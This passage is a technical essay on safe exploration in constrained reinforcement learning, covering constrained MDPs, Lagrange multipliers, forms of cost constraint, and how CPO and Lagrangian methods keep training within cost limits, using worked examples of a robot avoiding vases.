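# Safe exploration in constrained reinforcement learning, and what it shows about restricting exploration

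## Why restricting exploration might cost something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program controlling a robot or a game character, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors do harm, and safe exploration is the problem of keeping the agent within safety limits while it learns. Constrained reinforcement learning is the approach to this problem that researchers have measured most. The designer gives the agent a reward to maximize and sets a limit on a separate signal, called the *cost*, that counts unsafe events. This limit rules out some of what the agent could otherwise try, so the agent may learn less or learn more slowly. Researchers can measure this effect on a single task, but it is harder to say whether the measurements apply to training that keeps producing new tasks.

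### A robot, a box and some vases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei put similar objects into Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Their "vases" are small blocks that represent fragile objects, and touching or moving one adds to the robot's cost without changing its reward.

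In the room example, a *state* is everything at one moment that affects what happens next, namely the positions of the robot, the box and the vases, and how fast the robot is moving. An *action* is something the robot does, such as sending a command to its wheels. After each action, the room enters a new state and the robot receives a *reward*, which is a number. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives a probability to each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until the box arrives or time runs out, and the *return* is the total reward the robot collects in it (some versions give later rewards less weight). If the robot gets 50 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every step, a delivery in 10 steps has a return of 40, and a delivery in 20 steps has a return of 30. Learning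 means changing the policy to increase the average return.

Nobody tells the robot which actions are good. It starts with a policy that is close to random and learns what an action does by taking it. *Exploration* means taking actions that do not look best on current evidence, in order to learn from them. A robot that never explored might deliver the box once by a 20-step route and then repeat that route forever, never discovering the 10-step route. But a robot that only explored would never use what it learned, so every method has to balance the two.

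Amodei and colleagues pointed out that two common exploration methods, epsilon-greedy and R-max, do nothing to avoid disaster. Epsilon-greedy picks the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random action the rest of the time. R-max treats every untried action as if it were excellent. They added that more sophisticated methods could be worse. A random movement near a vase may well miss it, but a robot that carries out a sustained plan to see what lies behind the vases will probably hit one.

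### Safe learning and a safe result

An obvious remedy is to subtract points for every broken vase. This corrects the designer's omission, but the robot discovers the penalty by incurring it. OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. Even if the penalty is exactly right, the arm may flail at random early in training, because it has not yet learned anything better, and it could hit people working nearby.

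For learning to be safe, every policy the agent follows during training must keep to the constraints, as well as the final one. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, take this requirement to be the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each to control a robot on a small grid. The robot has to reach a goal cell on an island surrounded by water. Stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. At every step the robot receives its distance from the nearest water, which it could in principle use to stay clear. Both algorithms learned to solve the task, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times first.

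That count doesn't show how well constrained methods work, because neither algorithm had any way to use the distance signal. The case is still useful because the policy that earns the most reward on the island also stays out of the water, so the damage came entirely from the search. Someone checking only the finished policies would have found nothing wrong. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend scoring safety by both the cost of the final policy and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps.

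How much this matters depends on where the training happens. A simulator can restore a broken vase without any loss, so only the result of the training matters. Yang and colleagues accept that a faithful simulator or a very large amount of recorded data removes the need for safe exploration, but note that perfect simulators are rarely available for robotics and driving. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the agent learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world. Some real-world exploration will probably still be needed, because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation.

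### What an untried action can hide

A robot that is not allowed to try some actions may never learn that one of them is the best. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a two-action problem called "Heaven or Hell" as motivation. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An untried action may be the best one available, but trying it risks low reward forever. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good outcome here without a further assumption or outside help.

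Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all results in learning theory assume, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. The agent can then try every behavior, because it always has time to make up for a bad one. This assumption is reasonable in a room where someone replaces the vases between episodes, but it fails for a car, because driving well after a crash doesn't make up for the crash.

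Without that assumption, unrestricted exploration carries its own risks. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents whose behavior is guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually become as good as the best still available to them. To meet this guarantee, an agent must keep trying everything, over and over. The paper proves that, if no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means that it permanently loses the ability to bring about its own destruction, like someone locked in a padded room. A robot that moves boxes needs a much weaker guarantee, and the theorem does not predict that it will meet either fate. But the theorem does mean that exploring everything is a poor baseline for measuring the losses from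 restriction when some mistakes are permanent.

In practice, agents usually know more than the one in the two-action problem. Amodei and colleagues point out that a person who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book instead of a tiger, and needs very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. A robot can also use prior knowledge to choose a safer way to learn. It may have a rough map, a human to ask, or a region where even its worst action does no lasting damage.

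Yang and colleagues describe how learning proceeds from such a region. The agent keeps to a *feasible zone*, a set of state-action pairs from which it can always continue without breaking a constraint. It uses data gathered inside the zone to improve its model of the environment, and with the better model it can show that a somewhat larger zone is safe. This cycle repeats until the zone cannot grow without better information, which lies outside it. The method works only if the environment is continuous in some sense, so that what happens just inside the boundary is evidence about what happens just beyond it. Otherwise, the agent has no safe way to learn what happens outside the zone.

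### Three losses

"The cost of restricting exploration" can mean three different things, and much of the evidence is easy to misread if they run together.

- **Loss at the optimum** is the return that the agent gives up because the best permitted policy is worse than the best policy overall. The robot walks around the vases although the straight line through them is quicker.
- **Loss of learning speed** is the extra experience that the agent needs to find a good policy under a constraint. A robot that has to creep whenever it is near a vase takes 5,000 episodes to learn a route that it could otherwise have learned in 1,000.
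- **Loss of access** consists of the states or behaviors that a constrained learner can never find, however long it trains. A robot that may not enter a narrow lane until it is certain of clearing the vases never finds out that the lane is wide enough.

Some invented numbers show how a single score can combine separate losses. The robot still earns 50 points for delivery and loses 1 point per step. The straight line takes 10 steps and breaks vases, for a return of 40. The narrow lane takes 14 steps and breaks nothing, for a return of 36. The long way round takes 20 steps, for a return of 30. An unconstrained robot has learned the straight line by episode 1,000. A robot that must be certain the lane is safe before entering it averages only 22 at that point, because it is still learning the long way round. More training will raise its average to 30 but no higher. An experimenter who stops both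 robots at episode 1,000 sees a gap of 18 points: 4 from avoiding the vases, 6 from taking the long way round instead of the lane, and 8 from unfinished training.

| Loss | Points in the gap | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the optimum | 4 | Permission to break vases |
| Loss of access | 6 | A measurement of the lane from outside, or permission to risk a vase |
| Loss of learning speed | 8 | More episodes |

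Only the 4-point loss is strictly necessary to keep the vases unbroken, since even a robot with perfect knowledge of the room would lose those points. Losing the 6 points achieves nothing the designer asked for, because the lane is in fact safe, and no amount of further training recovers them. The 8-point loss is temporary, but in a real room the extra episodes take time and each one risks an accident.

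The type of limit also matters. A limit on average cost, such as one broken vase in ten episodes, leaves the robot much more room to experiment than a rule that no vase may ever break. Under the average limit, the robot may try the lane and learn from the result. We should therefore expect loss of access mainly under hard rules, and a benchmark that limits only average cost is poorly suited to detecting it.

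A constraint also doesn't have to slow learning down. Ray and colleagues conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s gives the algorithm useful prior information, and that algorithms with such information tend to need less experience because they search a narrower set of policies. This is reasonable, since a robot that learns early to avoid vases has more of each episode left to work on the box. Experiments would have to test whether the narrower search outweighs the added caution, and the answer could easily differ between tasks.

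### When the tasks keep coming

An open-ended curriculum is a training process that keeps generating new tasks, with no final task fixed in advance. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discusses one example, AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Training favored the variants the agent could learn most from, and the agent gradually acquired skills that carried over to tasks it had never trained on. Novelty began to level off after about a month, which the paper attributes to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network, so AdA was open-ended only for a while. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on what separates open-ended learning from neighboring ideas such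 as lifelong learning.

There is some reason to expect safety rules to carry over to new tasks. Ray and colleagues suggest that a learned cost function will often transfer better than a learned reward function, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that constraints that were suitable earlier may stop working as an open-ended system acquires skills and its environment changes with it. Both claims are arguments rather than measurements, and they may well be about different rules, since "do not strike a person" is more general than "stay out of the left half of the room".

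Even a rule that transfers perfectly may cause different losses in the new setting. Suppose the robot's cautious rule keeps it out of an empty alcove. This loss of access doesn't reduce return on the box task, so measuring return on that task will never detect it. If the curriculum later places a goal in the alcove, or a tool that a dozen subsequent tasks require, the same gap in the robot's experience causes a large loss. Loss of learning speed could shrink or grow, since the robot might learn once how to move around fragile things and reuse the skill, or it might have to learn caution afresh for every new kind of object. Loss at the optimum is hard even to define, because without a final task there is no single best policy to measure from.

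## What a constraint removes: constrained Markov decision processes

A limit on broken vases changes only which policies the designer will accept, not the room, the robot's motors or the reward for delivering the box. Someone who knows each policy's return and how many vases it breaks can calculate how much the limit lowers the best possible return. The standard model for this calculation is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which goes back to Altman (1999).

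### Costs, limits and permitted policies

An ordinary Markov decision process combines states, actions and rewards with a probability for each starting state and for each possible next state. The next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) define a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) by adding one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. A cost function gives a number to every step, as the reward does.

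Write R(π) for the average return of a policy π, C₁(π), …, Cₘ(π) for its average total costs, and d₁, …, dₘ for the limits. The problem is then:

maximize R(π) over all policies π with C₁(π) ≤ d₁, …, Cₘ(π) ≤ dₘ

The permitted set contains every policy that meets all the limits, and the constrained optimum is the policy in that set with the highest average return. Since the limits apply to average costs, a permitted policy can break more vases than the limit in some episodes if it breaks fewer in others. If the best policy overall is already in the permitted set, as on the island where the best route stayed out of the water, the limit does not change the optimum.

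### Three routes

Suppose that a robot in a new room has three ways to deliver its box. A detour has an average return of 6 and never breaks a vase. A lane has a return of 8 and breaks one vase in 30% of episodes, so its average cost is 0.3. The straight line has a return of 10 and breaks one vase every time. The robot can also pick a route at random at the start of each episode. If it takes the detour, the lane and the straight line in shares a, b and c of its episodes, the designer's problem is:

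maximize 6a + 8b + 10c, with 0.3b + c ≤ d, a + b + c = 1, and no share below zero

| Limit d | Best policy | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detour always | 6 |
| 0.1 | Lane in 1/3 of episodes, detour in the rest | 6.67 |
| 0.3 | Lane always | 8 |
| 0.5 | Lane in 5/7 of episodes, straight line in the rest | 8.57 |
| 1 | Straight line always | 10 |

Tightening the limit from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the best return by 1.33 points, while loosening it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds only 0.57. Below 0.3, a looser limit lets the robot swap the detour for the lane, which earns 2 more points for 0.3 more vases, or 6.67 points per vase. Above 0.3, the robot swaps the lane for the straight line, which earns 2 more points for 0.7 more vases, or 2.86 points per vase. The best return is therefore a *concave* function of the limit, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as the limit loosens.

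The robot should use a route only if no mix of the other routes gives a higher return at the same cost. If the lane had a return of 7, the robot would never use it, because taking the straight line in 30% of episodes and the detour in the rest has the same cost and a return of 7.2.

### Visit frequencies, and why the best policy may be random

The three-route problem is a *linear program*: the quantity to maximize and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. Every CMDP with finitely many states and actions is one too, with visit frequencies in place of route shares. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times in an episode that the agent takes action a in state s, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ. Average return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of x(s, a) times the pair's reward, and average cost is the same sum with costs instead of rewards.

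The frequencies also have to fit the environment. For every state s,

Σ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The sum on the left runs over actions, and the sum on the right runs over all state-action pairs. Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Visits to a state therefore equal starts there plus arrivals there. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that any nonnegative numbers satisfying these equations correspond to some policy. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives that policy's probability of taking action a in s.

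A standard solver can then find the constrained optimum, but only if it is given all the transition probabilities. A robot that is still learning does not have them, and Achiam and colleagues note that exact solutions are intractable for large or continuous problems anyway.

The linear program also shows why the best policy may have to randomize. Without a cost limit, the possible route shares form a triangle whose corners are the three pure routes. A linear objective always reaches its best value at a corner, so some pure route is optimal. A cost limit cuts off part of the triangle and creates new corners along its edges, where the robot mixes two routes. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for long-run averages in finite problems of a common type, that an agent with K constraints never needs to randomize in more than K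 states. The robot here has one constraint and randomizes only at the start.

Some designers will dislike randomized policies because they are harder to explain and to hold someone accountable for. But requiring a deterministic policy can lower the return. At a limit of 0.29, a robot that must commit to a single route has to take the detour and gets a return of 6, while a robot that randomizes between routes averages 7.93. Deterministic policies are also harder to compute. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a proof that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

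An ordinary finite problem has a deterministic policy that is best wherever the agent starts, but in a constrained problem the best policy can be random and can depend on how often the agent starts in each state. The same post gives a small example. An agent that starts on the right gains one point of reward and one point of safety. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for zero of both, or move right, which gains a point of reward and loses a point of safety. Only the first step counts, and the average safety score must not fall below zero. If 75% of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. If 60% do, it stays with probability 1/3, because more episodes gain safety points on the right and the agent can move from the left more often without breaking the constraint.

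*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that a limit on expected frequencies can leave only one optimal policy, which violates Bellman's principle. This principle, on which much of reinforcement learning is based, holds that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Limits on each actual run do not cause this problem.

### The multiplier as a price

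The designer can replace the limit with a charge. Choose a number λ ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and give every policy the score

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

A policy loses λ points for each unit of cost above the limit and gains λ points for each unit below it. A permitted policy has C(π) ≤ d, so its score is at least as high as its return. For any λ, the highest score among all policies is therefore an upper bound on the return the robot can get within the limit. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that makes this bound as low as possible.

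At a limit of 0.5, the detour scores 6 + 0.5λ, the lane 8 + 0.2λ and the straight line 10 − 0.5λ. The highest score sets the bound, which is 9.5 at λ = 1 (from the straight line) and 9 at λ = 5 (from the lane). The bound is lowest at λ = 2.86, where the lane and the straight line tie at 8.57. This equals the best return in the table, and 2.86 is also the number of points the robot gains per extra vase at that limit.

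The match holds in general wherever the curve of best returns has a single slope. The multiplier at the solution is the return given up per unit reduction in the cost limit. At a limit of 0.3 two slopes meet, so any λ from 2.86 to 6.67 gives the correct bound of 8. The upper value applies when the limit is tightened, and the lower value when it is loosened. Above a limit of 1 the multiplier is zero, because loosening the limit further doesn't raise the robot's best return.

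The Lagrange multiplier measures only how much return the best policy loses when the limit is tightened slightly. It doesn't measure how long a robot would take to find the best policy under either limit, or whether it could find it at all.

### Zero duality gap

In many optimization problems, even the lowest bound is above the true optimum, and the difference is called the *duality gap*. Average return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, so the usual guarantee for convex problems does not apply here, and there was reason to expect a gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every limit.

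The second proviso is *Slater's condition*, and the *safety margin* is how far the safest available policy stays below the limit. With a limit of 0.3, the three-route room has a margin of 0.3, because the detour breaks no vases. With a limit of zero, the room has no margin, since no policy can break fewer than zero vases. A total ban on cost therefore always fails the condition. The gap is still zero in this room, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

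The proof uses the fact that the best achievable return is a concave function of the cost limit. If we average the visit frequencies of the best policy for a tight limit and the best policy for a loose one, some policy has exactly those averages, because the set of achievable frequencies is convex. Its return and cost are also the averages of the two policies' returns and costs, because both are weighted sums of the frequencies. The best return at the halfway limit is therefore at least halfway between the two returns, which makes the function concave. Concavity and Slater's condition together are enough to make the duality gap zero.

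The result nearly holds when the policy is a neural network. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a small error ε, its visit frequencies differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε, so an agent that gives more weight to future rewards needs a more accurate network to keep the same bound.

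Even if a designer knew the right λ, replacing the limit with a single combined reward would give the right *value* but might not give the right *policy*. At a limit of 0.5 and λ = 2.86, the lane, the straight line and every mixture of the two score 8.57. An ordinary learning algorithm could therefore settle on the straight line, which breaks twice as many vases as the limit allows, and the mistake would not show in its score.

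*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a case in which every fixed weighting fails in this way. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. If one region has a larger weight, the agent never visits the other. If the weights are equal but small, it spends too much time at the base, and if they are equal but large, it stays in one region forever. At the equal weighting between these two cases, every policy scores the same. The paper solves this by adjusting the weights while the agent acts, so that a neglected region becomes steadily more attractive, and by letting the policy depend on the current weights.

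### What each kind of limit lets a learner try

A standard CMDP limits average cost, but designers often want something stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven forms of constraint, and other forms limit the worst outcomes specifically. To see how they differ, suppose the room has a second lane that runs past a shelf. In 3% of episodes in this lane, the robot topples the shelf and breaks ten vases at once, and otherwise it breaks none. In both lanes, all the danger is at one narrow point.

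| What the designer limits | Original lane | Shelf lane | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost: average vases per episode | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chance constraint: share of episodes with any breakage | 30% | 3% | 100% |
| Conditional value at risk: average vases in the worst 10% of episodes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Per-state limit: highest average cost of the next step in any state | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
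| Almost-sure limit: most vases in any episode | 1 | 10 | 1 |

**Expected cost** gives a learner the most freedom. At a limit of 0.3, the robot may take the straight line in three episodes out of ten and the detour in the rest, so it can measure the straight line's reward. But the limit treats the two lanes as equally safe.

A **chance constraint** favors the shelf lane because it counts bad episodes regardless of how bad they are. Once a robot has broken one vase, breaking more in the same episode doesn't count, so the constraint no longer limits how roughly the robot experiments.

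*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), by contrast, as a cap on the expected loss in the worst share of cases. It suggests CVaR for medical treatment, where a rare but severe outcome matters more than the average. A learner under this cap can make frequent small mistakes but must avoid actions that occasionally go very wrong.

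With a **per-state limit**, the robot cannot offset danger in one place with caution elsewhere. If the limit is 0.1 in every state, a robot at the narrow point of either lane may continue with probability at most one third, even if it reaches that point only once in a thousand episodes. It can still learn what lies beyond, but slowly.

An **almost-sure limit** must hold with probability 1. If the designer sets it below one vase, the agent can only take the detour. A hard rule like this makes loss of access likely. But the designer chooses the level separately from the certainty. An almost-sure limit of one vase per episode lets the agent take the straight line in every episode, which an expected-cost limit of 0.3 does not.

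These forms are partly interchangeable. Wachi and colleagues show that a robot can meet an almost-sure limit on total cost by tracking its remaining allowance and never taking a step whose cost exceeds what remains. They also use the fact that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same bound to enforce a chance constraint through an ordinary limit on total cost. The guarantee is exact without discounting. Discounting can let the probability exceed its limit, by an amount that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

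The conversion is stricter than the original constraint, though. A robot that enters a forbidden zone in 3% of episodes and stays for ten steps each time averages 0.3 unsafe steps per episode. It satisfies a 5% chance constraint, but a designer who enforces that constraint by capping average unsafe steps at 0.05 will reject it. The cap is more convenient to work with, but the best policy it allows can perform somewhat worse than the best policy the chance constraint allows.

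Wachi and colleagues conclude that almost-sure limits usually give more safety and less reward. They also found that algorithms for limits on total cost are mostly designed for safety once learning has converged, while those for almost-sure limits on each step are typically designed for safety during training as well. Results from the two groups are therefore hard to compare, because the limits differ in both how strict they are and how early they apply.

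### Constraints or a fixed penalty

The main alternative to a limit is a fixed penalty for every broken vase. Ray and colleagues give two arguments against this. The first is that nobody can check before training whether a penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful.

With a penalty below 2.86 points per vase, the robot takes the straight line. Between 2.86 and 6.67 it takes the lane, and above 6.67 it takes the detour. A designer who will accept 0.3 vases per episode needs a penalty in the middle range, but that range depends on the returns of all three routes, which the robot has yet to learn. If someone later doubles the reward for delivery and every route's return doubles, the right penalty doubles too, but a limit of 0.3 stays correct. At a limit of 0.5, the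 best policy is a mixture of routes, which the robot won't reliably choose under any penalty. The designer could adjust the penalty between training runs until the number of broken vases is right, but in a real room every failed run breaks vases.

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) takes the same side for deep learning in general and lists the arguments for penalties. They fit into standard training software and often work well enough. Some goals are soft preferences with no natural threshold, so any limit would be arbitrary. Constrained problems can also be hard to solve, because the algorithm has to estimate the constraints from small samples and may oscillate or diverge. The paper replies that convenience does not justify turning a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off. That seems right for requirements that really are non-negotiable, and penalties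 remain a reasonable choice for the rest.

*Multi-objective* reinforcement learning also keeps reward and cost separate. It treats both as objectives and looks for policies that suit different trade-offs between them, so in the three-route room it would produce all three routes without choosing one. Ray and colleagues prefer constraints because safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system usefully safer. The limit marks that point, and multi-objective learning has no standard equivalent. This argument holds only if safety does saturate at the limit. With a limit of 1, the constrained robot takes the straight line and breaks a vase every time, although giving up 2 of its 10 points would prevent 70% of the breakages. If harm below the limit still matters, the designer has set the limit too high or needs a penalty as well.

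Ray and colleagues also make the familiar argument that even the right penalty does not keep the agent safe while it learns, but specifying a limit does not either. They acknowledge that the CMDP framework defines the permitted policies and the best one among them, but does not describe how an agent can stay within the permitted set while it learns. Whether the agent stays within that set depends on the algorithm.

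## How the algorithms keep training within limits

A robot changes its policy many times during training, and any of these policies may break too many vases. Two families of algorithm try to prevent this. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts the cost of a new policy before the robot runs it, and chooses among policies whose predicted cost is within the limit. Lagrangian methods instead penalize the robot for cost, and adjust the penalty according to how much cost it has just incurred.

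Both algorithms work in rounds, in which the robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and the algorithm then uses the data to change the policy. Neither algorithm blocks any action during a round. In the original CPO experiments, a four-legged robot with episodes of up to 500 steps collected 100,000 steps per round, so it ran even a bad policy for about 200 episodes before the algorithm could correct it.

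### Predicting the cost of a new policy

The data in a batch come from the old policy, but the algorithm needs to know the cost of a new one. To connect the two, CPO uses the *cost advantage* of an action. This is the extra cost, on average, of taking that action once and then returning to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, the difference in total cost is exactly

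C(π′) − C(π) = (average cost advantage per step) / (1 − γ)

where the new policy chooses the actions and the average runs over the states that the new policy visits. Nobody knows those states until the robot has run the new policy. CPO therefore averages over the states that the old policy visited, and calls the result a *surrogate*. It predicts the change in return in the same way.

Suppose the robot enters the lane in 10% of episodes and, once there, speeds through the narrow point 10% of the time, which always breaks a vase. Its average cost is 0.01. A candidate policy raises both probabilities to 50%, so its true cost is 0.25. The surrogate counts each change as if the other had not happened. Entering the lane more often adds 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and speeding more often adds another 0.04, so the predicted cost is 0.09. With a limit of 0.1, the algorithm would accept a policy that breaks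 vases at two and a half times the allowed rate.

If the candidate raises both probabilities only to 20%, the prediction is 0.03 and the true value is 0.04. The error in this example is the product of the two changes, so it shrinks much faster than the changes do. Predictions from old data are therefore reliable only for policies close to the old one.

Achiam and colleagues proved a general version of this:

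C(π′) ≤ C(π) + (surrogate change in cost) + 2γεD / (1 − γ)²

Here D is the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the old policy visited. The distance in one state is half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities. The number ε is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's average cost advantage.

The proof has two steps. First, changing the action probabilities by D changes the visit frequencies by at most 2γD/(1 − γ) in total, because a different action now can lead the robot to different states for the rest of the episode. Second, each unit of that change alters the average cost advantage by at most ε, and dividing by 1 − γ turns the average into a total. A matching lower bound limits how far the return can fall below its predicted value.

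### One CPO update

An algorithm could add the whole error term to the predicted cost and accept only policies that stay within the limit even then. If the first policy met the limit and the estimates were exact, every later policy would meet it too, and the return would never fall. But when γ is close to 1 the error term is so large that the robot would barely change its policy from round to round. CPO leaves the term out and limits the size of the change directly:

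maximize the predicted return, with predicted cost ≤ d and average KL divergence from the old policy ≤ δ

*KL divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same. The policies that satisfy the second condition form the *trust region*, and δ is the step size.

Solving this exactly for a neural network with thousands of weights would take too long. For small steps, the predicted return and cost are close to linear in the weights, and the KL divergence is close to quadratic. If x is the change in the weights, the problem becomes:

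maximize gᵀx, with c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The vectors g and b hold the rates at which return and cost change with each weight, c is the current cost minus the limit, and H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. If some step satisfies both conditions, the best one has the form

x = t H⁻¹(g − λb)

This reduces thousands of unknowns to two: a step length t and a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is again a weight on cost. A formula gives both when there is one constraint, but with several, the algorithm solves a small dual problem with one multiplier per constraint.

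An example with two weights shows how this affects the search. Suppose the trust region is a circle of radius 1. Each unit of the first weight raises return by 0.6 and doesn't affect cost, while each unit of the second raises return by 0.8 and cost by 1.

| Current cost | Change in the two weights | Multiplier λ | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the limit | +0.6, +0.8 | 0 | +1.00 |
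| 0.6 below the limit | +0.8, +0.6 | 0.35 | +0.96 |
| At the limit | +1, 0 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| 0.5 above the limit | +0.87, −0.5 | 1.15 | +0.12 |
| 1.5 above the limit | 0, −1 | none | −0.80 |

In the top row, the algorithm takes the step it would take without a cost limit. As the cost approaches the limit, the step turns toward changes that increase return without adding cost. In the bottom row, no step inside the circle brings the cost down to the limit, so CPO takes a *recovery step*, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores return.

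The formula relies on approximations, so CPO checks each proposed step against the batch. If the surrogate cost is over the limit or the policy has moved too far, a *line search* shortens the step and checks again. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace the remaining errors to limited samples, the linear and quadratic approximations, and an approximate method for applying H⁻¹, and note that the recovery steps these errors make necessary waste data.

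To leave some room for error, Achiam and colleagues also used *cost shaping*. They trained a small network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task, and added this probability to the cost. The robot then incurs some cost for approaching the vases, even before it touches one.

CPO therefore restricts the search only when a step would cross the limit. Until then, the multiplier is zero and reward alone determines the direction, although the trust region keeps every step short. Cost shaping makes the restriction start slightly earlier. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) attribute CPO's tendency to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it to this late start and to noisy cost estimates. Their method, C-TRPO, changes how the trust region measures distance, so that any policy at the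 limit is infinitely far away. Steps toward the limit become shorter as the policy gets closer. C-TRPO reduced violations in their experiments but did not eliminate them, because it still has to estimate the cost.

### What the guarantee allows

Leaving out the error term weakens the guarantee. If CPO solves its update exactly, the new policy satisfies

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

With a step size of 0.01, a discount of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, the permitted excess is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If the robot can incur at most 1 unit of cost per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100. The guarantee therefore permits every policy, even one that is unsafe at every step. Achiam and colleagues used a discount of 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the permitted excess to about 560, while their cost limits were between 0.1 and 10.

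At the same ε, reducing the excess from 140 to 1 would take a step size about 20,000 times smaller. In practice, ε also shrinks as the policies get closer, so the step size needn't shrink quite that much, but learning would still be very slow. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that the bound also ignores error in estimating costs from a finite batch.

The bound is loose because it assumes that every change in where the robot goes takes it to the worst possible state. Real tasks are rarely like that, so CPO may do much better than its guarantee, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

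Tangri and Calliess extended CPO to limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit, rather than the average cost. Because their method uses only the average and standard deviation of the cost, the average must be about 4.4 standard deviations below the limit to keep that probability below 5% for any distribution. With a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 3, the average cost can be at most about 12. This restricts the robot much earlier than CPO does, and it rules out some policies that meet the 5% requirement.

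### A price that follows the cost

A Lagrangian method treats the multiplier as something to learn. After each round, it applies the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the average cost in the latest batch and η is a learning rate. It then improves the policy with a standard algorithm, using return minus λ times cost as the objective. If the robot has broken too many vases, the price of a vase goes up, and if it has broken fewer than the limit allows, the price comes down. CPO works out its multiplier from scratch in every round, whereas here each multiplier is the previous one plus a correction.

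The multiplier is therefore a running total of past violations, so it adjusts late. Suppose the limit is 25 and the right multiplier is 1. At a multiplier of 0, each round of learning raises the average cost by 10. At 1 the cost stays the same, and at 2 it falls by 10. The robot starts at a cost of 5 with a multiplier of 0, and η is 0.02. The two right-hand columns of the table include the proportional correction described below.

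| Round | Multiplier, running total only | Cost | Multiplier, with correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 43 | 0.70 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 47 | 1.11 | 37 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 47 | 1.29 | 34 |
| 7 | 1.45 | 43 | 1.33 | 31 |
| 8 | 1.81 | 35 | 1.28 | 28 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 25 | 1.20 | 26 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 15 | 1.12 | 25 |
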